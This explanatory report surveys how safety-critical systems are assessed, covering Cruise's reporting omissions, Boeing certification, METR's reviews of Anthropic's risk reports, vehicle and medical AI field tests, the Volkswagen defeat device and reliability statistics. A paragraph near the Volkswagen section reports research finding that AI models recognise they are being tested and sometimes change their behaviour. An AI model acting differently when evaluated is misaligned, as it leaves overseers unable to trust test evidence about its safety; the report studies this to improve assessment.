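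Cruise met regulators the next day. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings, according to a January 2024 report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Staff planned to let a video show what had happened, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in several meetings, and they did not describe the dragging aloud. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

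California's motor vehicle department learned of the second movement from another government agency and asked for the footage. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting and, separately, to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

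Someone who read the first account would have correctly understood that a human driver caused the initial collision. The omission hid a separate fault in the taxi's software, which could recur in other taxis. NHTSA could penalise Cruise because a 2021 order required companies to report such crashes. A misleading voluntary self-assessment would not have breached such an order.

### A certification failure without AI

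The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS, the flight control system that contributed to both crashes, was conventional software rather than AI. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when one sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and false readings from that sensor activated it on both flights.

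*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result, and that several Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

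In principle, these employees were a stronger safeguard than the AI Act's internal control, since they had a duty to the regulator. They also had the knowledge of the product that defenders of self-assessment value. But their careers depended on the company whose work they judged. Liability did not prevent the failure either, although the crashes and the grounding of the aircraft cost Boeing around 20 billion dollars. A 2020 US law requires the FAA to approve such employees individually and prohibits managers from interfering with them.

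The four-second assumption shows how a company's designers and its own assessors can miss the same problem. If both expect pilots to react quickly, a review will tend to confirm that expectation. Boeing had a test result that contradicted it, and an outside reviewer who saw that result would have had less reason to explain it away.

### Outside reviews of a frontier developer

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun to let outsiders examine their safety assessments. These assessments concern a possible catastrophe, for which no accident records exist, so nobody can check the developer's verdict the way Wong and colleagues checked Epic's. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and published the results as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's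 work several times.

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research to be very low. One of those reviews, METR (2026), agreed in May but said the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic's summary also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone.

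Anthropic's August report addressed the danger that AI might speed up AI research too quickly for safety work to keep up. The company's warning threshold was twice the pace of progress before AI assistance. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold but was less confident of this than before. The public version gave the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said a figure above two was plausible.

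METR read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

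The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Brinsa reports that METR's main benchmark analysis put the speed-up at about 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's public statement fairly described its central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold, which is what readers would most want to know about an early warning. Access seems to have changed METR's expectations as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

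The terms of access have varied. For a September evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mostly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the text. METR was unpaid, so it had one less reason to please the company, but it still needed the company's cooperation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

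METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for the assessment that accompanied the November review, and kept control of its conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could say where the important redactions were. Readers therefore have a second opinion from people who saw the data, but they still cannot check it themselves.

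### What would make a self-assessment credible

A developer can make its assessment more credible by fixing the criteria before it sees the results. Epic's figures would have been easier to interpret if hospitals had agreed beforehand on what counted as sepsis and how early a warning had to come. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds for the August report. The Next Web reports that the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to the report, the company's models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold, so they may well have met the old one. A company can have good reasons to replace a vague criterion, but it should then publish the result under both versions.

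Someone outside the developer also needs to be able to check the data. Publishing everything would expose patients' records and trade secrets, so it is often more practical to use an assessor under a confidentiality agreement. Some data can be made public, as Waymo's crash data are. The Michigan team did not need Epic's cooperation because the hospital had its own scores and patient records, and regulators could help other buyers run similar checks. The safety case registry that Lee and colleagues propose would let oversight bodies trace changes between versions, which might reveal that a threshold had changed.

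A duty to report failures has to cover failed tests as well as accidents. The Boeing simulator session was six years before the first crash, so a duty that began with the first accident would have come too late for the 189 people on board. The penalties for breaking the duty also have to be large enough to matter to the developer. Cruise's two federal penalties totalled 2 million dollars, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors, but losing its permits took its driverless cars off California's roads.

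Finally, the assessor should not depend on the developer's goodwill. METR has no right to return next year, and Anthropic decides what it may see. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of Anthropic's governance, can now demand an outside review of the risk reports, but The Next Web wrote after the August report that the Trust had not done so.

Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, takes effect in January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 2028. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that similar laws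 in California and New York do not require these audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) adds that the Act has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results.

The law applies only to developers of very large general-purpose models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Cooley, 2026). A sepsis predictor or a braking system would fall far below that threshold. A compliance audit can establish whether a company followed its published safety framework, but a company could follow a weak framework and still pass. The developer also hires the auditor, and could look for a more lenient one after a critical report. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself, or by requiring a company that dismisses an auditor to publish the auditor's account of why. Under the UN's rules for automated vehicles, authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management themselves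 before they approve a vehicle.

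## What does physical testing reveal that other methods miss?

Physical testing is the most direct way to find dangers that nobody thought to model. An auditor can check only the hazards that a manufacturer has written down, and a simulator contains only what its programmers put into it, but a car on a real road encounters low sun, mud on its camera, worn tyres and oddly dressed pedestrians whether or not anybody listed them. Physical testing also provides measurements for judging how far to trust a simulator or a synthetic dataset. Stocco and colleagues, for example, obtained such measurements from a toy car's laps of a real track.

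*Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026) draws on eight years of data from working robots made by Burro. Unexpected problems included sensor interference, greenhouses that kept changing, and positioning errors caused by satellite signals bouncing off structures. Programmers can add all of these to a simulator, but usually only after a robot has had trouble with them.

### Braking for a pedestrian at night

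The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, regularly tests the systems that brake cars automatically for pedestrians. Like Liu and colleagues with their Tesla, it needs no help from the manufacturers. Earlier research had found that these systems reduce police-reported pedestrian crashes by day but not at night. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 models towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road to see whether clothing and street lighting made a difference.

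The cars were a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all travelling at 40 km/h. The dummy wore white, black, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips arranged to highlight the movement of a human body. Average light levels at the crossing were 0, 10 or 20 lux, set using light towers. All 12 combinations of clothing and road lighting were tested with low-beam headlights. A thirteenth condition used high beams, with the dummy in black and no road lighting.

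The CX-5 hit the dummy in 88 percent of its trials, the CR-V in 84 percent and the Forester in 2 percent. The Forester stopped completely in all but one trial, which implies about 50 trials, or around four per combination. That is too few to compare outfits closely, but the totals clearly show that the CX-5 and CR-V had a serious problem.

The average speed reductions show how much depended on details:

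| Clothing and lighting | CR-V | CX-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Black, low beams, no road lighting | None | 30% |
| Black, high beams, no road lighting | 40% | 68% |
| Reflective strips | None | None |

The cars responded worse to the strips than to plain black clothing. With the dummy in black, the CX-5 slowed somewhat even without road lighting, and the CR-V slowed somewhat when the towers were on. Neither car slowed at all when the dummy wore the strips. Runners and road workers wear such strips to be visible to drivers, and a designer would have expected them to help a camera too.

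Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate, or that the detection software may not handle variations in how people look at night well. Testing a finished car cannot easily show which explanation is right, because the testers see only whether it brakes. But the Forester's results show that a production car of the same year could manage the task, so darkness alone does not explain the other two cars' poor results.

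The CR-V had previously earned an "advanced" rating from IIHS for pedestrian braking at night, one step below the Forester's "superior", according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). IIHS had not rated the CX-5 at night. The dummies in that standard test always wear black shirts and blue trousers. A rating combines several kinds of run, so it is not directly comparable with the later collision rate. But a buyer relying on the rating would not have expected the CR-V to hit the dummy in five trials out of six.

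Engineers who tune a car until it does well in a standard test may, without cheating, fit it to the speeds, lighting and clothes used in that test, much as a network can fit itself to the pedestrians in its training images. Changing the test exposes the problem. When IIHS introduced a tougher test of automatic braking for vehicles ahead, it rated only one of the first ten small SUVs good, two acceptable, three marginal and four poor. According to IIHS research, this technology also prevents as many as half of all front-to-rear crashes, so a car can do badly in the harder test and still be much safer than one without it.

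Engineers could have discovered the problem with the strips in simulation if they had thought of trying them and had correctly modelled how the material reflects headlight beams back at a camera. Now that they know about the problem, they can simulate thousands of variations much more cheaply than they could stage them. They would still need a few more nights on the track to check that the simulated strips affect the camera as the real ones do.

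### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system can also be as accurate in use as in the laboratory and still fail some of the people it serves. Google found this with software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness if not caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's neural network could, in principle, return a result within ten minutes.

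The system had already done well on stored photographs, including 25,326 from Thailand's national screening programme used in a validation study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019). All of those images were clear enough to grade, so the study could not show what would happen to patients whose photographs were not.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the software in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them. They found that the clinics could not always produce images of the quality the model required. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were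 rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also had to send each image over the internet, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited screening to ten patients in two hours.

None of this would count as an error in a test on stored, gradable images. Refusing to judge a blurred photograph is prudent and keeps the accuracy score high. But a patient without a car or a day off work may never get to the second clinic, and her disease then goes untreated, just as if the system had missed it.

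The software's accuracy itself held up in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The software detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, while the specialists detected 84.8 percent. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of the other patients. The study excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph, so it also provides little evidence about the hardest cases. Google reports that the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings.

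### What the MASAI trial established

Watching a clinic can reveal a problem, but only a comparison group can show whether patients do better or worse with the software. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden used one in MASAI, a randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results.

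Between April 2021 and December 2022, the team randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

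The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of these rates is 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

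The trial protocol allowed interval cancers to increase by up to 20 percent before AI-supported screening would count as unacceptably worse. The upper limit was 18 percent, so AI-supported screening met that standard. The trial did not show that the software prevents interval cancers, although AusDoc claimed a 12 percent cut in its headline.

Other results were clearer. Screening detected 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the control group. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent and screening found 29 percent more cancers.

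These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Some might never have caused harm, and treating those women would have been unnecessary. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many of the extra cancers were of each kind.

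A test on stored mammograms would have measured the software alone. In a clinic, a radiologist who sees a low score may look less carefully, and one who sees a marked area may call back a healthy woman. MASAI's results include both effects and everything else that changed when radiologists worked with the software, so they apply to radiologists and software together. Because at least one radiologist read every examination, the trial provides no evidence for letting the software clear women by itself.

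### From the simulator to the aircraft

Engineers often train flight controllers by reinforcement learning in a simulator, because learning by trial and error on real aircraft would destroy many of them. The first real flights then show where the simulator was wrong.

*Learning to Fly Omnidirectional Micro Aerial Vehicles with an End-To-End Control Network* (2023) describes flight tests of a small aircraft that can hover at unusual angles. The team needed about 12 real flight tests before the aircraft flew stably. During that process, they retrained the control network with a different training objective, sensor noise and motor delays. The flights therefore helped correct the simulator as well as the controller.

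The team then chose flights that would test the simulator's assumptions. The aircraft hovered a few centimetres above the ground, where its own airflow disturbs it, and at a 60-degree roll, where an error in the modelled centre of mass matters more. A motion capture system helped track its position throughout, so these flights did not test the controller with only the sensors it could carry outdoors.

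A failed flight does not always reveal its cause. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a learned controller steered a real aircraft towards a target. The first flights went badly, and the team could not tell whether the fault lay in the controller or in the system that located the target. They then switched to a virtual target, which the aircraft did not need to detect. After six engagements with a stationary virtual target, they concluded that the controller had transferred successfully from simulation. It also performed well overall in eight engagements with a moving virtual target.

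The flights also revealed behaviour that the simulator could not have shown. Each training run ended when the aircraft reached the target, so the controller had never learned what to do after an interception. In the real flights, the aircraft flew through the virtual target and, in three of the six stationary engagements, made an aggressive manoeuvre to get it back in view. Such a sudden manoeuvre could be dangerous near the ground or other aircraft, although stopping the simulation at interception probably seemed like a harmless convenience.

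Flight tests can also check a safeguard around a controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of software that keeps an aircraft within set safety limits. The tests used the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that an AI system can fly. The software passed all 14 test points in September 2024, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human pilot was in the loop, so the tests do not show how the software would handle an AI pilot's commands, which might be quite different from a human's.

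Even a test in a real fighter omits many of the conditions of combat. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the VISTA aircraft can perform live air-to-air engagements under AI control, but without real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. Testing in VISTA also takes too much time and money to support a plan for more than a thousand autonomous combat aircraft, so most of their development will have to happen in simulators, with flights reserved for checking them.

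### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear example of a product that met emissions limits only during testing, though they contained no AI and the danger was pollution rather than collisions. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving, the software reduced those controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

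The laboratory test was also a physical test, with a real engine and exhaust. But the car stood on rollers while a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds, which made the test easy to recognise. For example, a car moving fast while nobody turns the steering wheel is probably not on a road. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's violation notice, which lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the clues.

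Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars and measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more good results, because software in the Volkswagens reduced emissions during the test. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that regulators uncovered the software after independent analysis. The EPA issued its notice on 18 September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening cars for such software. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

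The case shows that when regulators use a fixed procedure to compare cars fairly, manufacturers also know exactly what a test looks like. Regulators can keep the fixed test for comparison and add unannounced road tests, which the software cannot reliably distinguish from ordinary driving.

AI systems may recognise a test without anyone programming them to. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, write that current models often state that they are in a test and occasionally change their behaviour in response, which weakens evidence from artificial settings. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so tests can understate how safely a system behaves.

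### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

One collision is enough to disprove the claim that a car always stops for pedestrians, but no number of successful stops can prove it. The CX-5's collisions established a fault that its maker could not reasonably dispute. The Forester's successes are good evidence of how it responds at 40 km/h to an adult dummy crossing at night, but they don't show what it would do at 60 km/h, in rain, or if a child stepped out from behind a van.

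Physical tests can include conditions that nobody listed, but only if those conditions occur during the test. A test on a dry track, for example, would not show what happens when mud from a wet farm track gets onto a camera. Fieldwork only in Thai clinics with good lighting and fast internet would have missed the two problems that mattered most to patients. Engineers chose the 14 test points on VISTA, so even though the aircraft was real, the tests could leave out situations the engineers had not thought of, as a list of simulated scenarios can.

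Physical testing reveals a fault that appears in most trials, like the CR-V's, within an evening. Any track test will almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a million drives, and a long field trial probably will too. After a clean result, testers can say that failures are uncommon in the conditions they tried, and the more trials they ran, the rarer they can say failures are.

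## How much testing would it take to show that serious failures are rare?

Testers can turn a clean record into an upper limit on the failure rate with a short calculation. Suppose that in every mile a car has the same small probability p of causing a death, whatever happened in the miles before. The probability of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − p, so the probability of getting through n miles is

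(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

For 95 percent confidence, this probability has to fall to 5 percent. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so n is about 3/p.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

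The 95 percent confidence level means that a car no safer than human drivers would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a car that passes is safer than human drivers. Safer cars can easily fail. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe would have a 74 percent chance.

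The rule requires fewer tests when people tolerate a higher failure rate. To show that diagnostic software misses fewer than one stroke in 1,000, a hospital would need to test it on about 3,000 scans of strokes without a miss, which would be a large but feasible study.

### RAND's larger figures

A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will probably have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed when failures occur. They did the same for injuries and crashes, using human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles:

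| Aim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% better than human drivers is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from how much a count varies by chance. The margin of error on a count of x events is about 1.96 × √x, which equals 20 percent of the count when there are 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

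The third row is for a car that really is 20 percent safer. The test would have only a 50 percent chance of detecting the improvement after 5 billion miles, and an 80 percent chance after 11 billion. If the car were only 5 percent safer, the test would take 215 billion miles.

These figures are too low because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. The American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car could be safer than human drivers when the test began but not by the end. The 2013 rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test.

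In December 2025 Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called RAND's estimate that 100 test cars would take 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles "just silly". He wrote on a mailing list for safety engineers that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was asking whether to allow autonomous cars onto the roads in large numbers, and 100,000 is already a large number. Even if those cars were as safe as human drivers, about 96 people would die before they had covered the distance. Waymo's fleet now drives far more than 100 test cars could, but in commercial service.

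### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers met the same problem decades earlier. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, and by the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that at the permitted rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years. This implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in that time, so the test would need about 30 times as many hours as the fleet flies.

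In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years.

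Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result for an observer with no prior opinion of the system. Under their model, if a system has run for t hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After a thousand failure-free hours, it therefore has a 50% chance of completing another thousand, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing another billion.

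Both papers considered ways to avoid such long tests. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on a program whose failure rate had dropped steeply as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

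Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Neural networks trained on similar images would probably share weaknesses too.

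Testing can't easily rule out a tendency for versions to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably include no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then estimate one joint failure in several billion hours, which is hundreds of times too optimistic.

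A good development method doesn't provide enough confidence either. Even if a method had produced eight sufficiently reliable systems in eight attempts, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give only a 90 percent chance that the ninth would be reliable enough. Few developers could show that their first eight systems had met such a target.

The two papers therefore concluded that testing could not demonstrate this level of reliability before a system entered service. Most airliners have turned out to be very safe, though the Boeing 737 MAX was an exception. As Strigini points out, regulators have to decide whether a new type will be as safe as most others or one of the rare exceptions.

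Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that their argument still held, but denied having set one numerical limit for all systems. The limit depends partly on how fast a test can run. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system receiving one input a day met even their target, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would save no time. Faster simulated testing also raises other doubts, such as whether the test equipment is correct and detects every failure.

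Engineers can also design systems that don't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety systems have to provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

### The conditions behind the calculation

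The zero-failure rule assumes that test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. Suppose 2 percent of a 275-million-mile test, or 5.5 million miles, takes place in snow. If no one dies in those miles, the tester can claim only that the death rate in snow is below about 55 per 100 million miles, which is 50 times the average for human drivers. If the company then expands to a city with long winters, the limit calculated from the whole test no longer applies there.

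The rule also assumes that the miles are independent. A car that drives the same ten-mile route 1,000 times encounters far fewer new situations than one that drives 10,000 varied miles. If the miles came in blocks of ten with identical outcomes, 275 million miles would provide only as much evidence as 27.5 million independent miles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this problem, but a tester still needs some idea of how strongly the results are linked.

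Somebody also has to notice every failure. This is usually easy for road deaths, but much harder for alarms that hospital software failed to raise. If the records include only half of all failures, the test has to be twice as long.

In a supervised test, developers also have to work out which failures the safety driver prevented, by reconstructing what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, caution that such reconstructions depend on a model and may not establish whether the driver prevented a failure. For example, a pedestrian might have stepped back if the car had kept going.

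Finally, the rule assumes the car stays the same. If a developer with 100 test cars updates the software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. If no one dies in that distance, the developer can claim only that the version causes fewer than about 164 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

### Counting what engineers already know

RAND's calculation leaves out what engineers learned before test driving began, but Bayesian statistics can include it. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and then raises or lowers those probabilities according to how well each rate predicted the test results. When failures are very rare, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few people could justify a complete set of probabilities for rates around one in 100 million.

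Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, adapted a method from fields such as nuclear safety called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs and then uses the worst prior that is consistent with them. For driverless cars there are two:

- With probability θ, the death rate is at or below the engineering goal, ε.
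- The rate cannot be below a certain floor, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

Many priors fit these beliefs. If the test has no deaths, the worst one puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε, which is the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining probability goes on a rate just above p, the limit that the assessor hopes to establish, because a clean record is weaker evidence against this rate than against any higher one. Bayes' rule then gives

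odds that the rate is below p = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human death rate and the goal to a rate 100 times lower. With θ at 90 percent, the odds before testing are 9 to 1. Reaching 95 percent confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, requires multiplying those odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death.

The result changes greatly with θ. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and the other two come from the same formula:

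| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

The conservative method requires less driving than RAND's only if the assessor is more than about 50 percent sure, before any road test, that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that part of this confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely. Engineers could check such a system by conventional means because it needn't use machine learning. The researchers accept that nobody yet knows how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want. The saving of 206 million miles therefore depends on finding evidence to support the 90 percent confidence.

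### When deaths occur during the test

The comparison reverses when the test includes deaths. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, considered a fleet with 43 deaths, the number expected in RAND's 5 billion miles if the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers. They also tried an ordinary Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, in which every failure rate is equally likely at the start:

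| Method | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with 43 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 275 million | 5.0 billion |
| Uniform prior | 275 million | 6.4 billion |
| Conservative, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 78.9 billion |

With 43 deaths, the conservative method needs 12 to 16 times as many miles as the other two methods. The comparison with RAND slightly exaggerates the difference, because RAND's 5 billion miles would show only that the death rate is below the human rate, while the conservative figure and the third figure are for a limit 20 percent lower. With the limit set at the human rate, the conservative formula still gives about 64 billion miles.

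The difference arises because the worst prior changes once there are deaths. Under this prior, a car that meets its goal has a death rate at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in a million billion miles. A car that safe would almost never have 43 deaths, so under this prior the deaths are very strong evidence that the car missed its goal. Raising the floor to one death in a trillion miles would reduce the 78.9 billion miles to about 45 billion. Nobody can measure either floor directly, so an assessor should report how much the answer depends on the choice of floor.

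Zhao and colleagues consider the extra mileage worthwhile for public safety, because the other methods make optimistic assumptions that nobody has justified. They also caution that the worst prior depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit differs from the one that gives the highest expected death rate, and using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic.

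Salako and Muhammad found a related problem: knowing which kind of failure occurred can prevent an assessor from ever regaining confidence in a system. They studied software that decides whether a driverless car should intervene, which can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a hazard. Suppose two assessors start with the same beliefs, which set a minimum for the total failure rate but not for each kind of failure, and the software then fails once. An assessor who knows only that it failed can regain 95 percent confidence after enough correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was loses all confidence, and no number of correct decisions can restore it, because their starting beliefs allow that a good system would almost never fail in that way.

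So the assessor with the less detailed record reaches the more favourable conclusion, even though both assessors reason conservatively. Setting a separate floor for each kind of failure lets the better-informed assessor recover too, but requires evidence about how often each kind occurs.

### Carrying miles over to a new version

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. It considers data from earlier versions probably unusable for machine-learned components, because nobody can explain well enough how the new model differs from the old one. Littlewood and Strigini had made a similar point about conventional software, where there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate.

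Even if 20 updates in a row have made a car safer, the 21st can still introduce a fatal fault. A trend extrapolated from those updates would continue to show improvement until the fault caused a failure.

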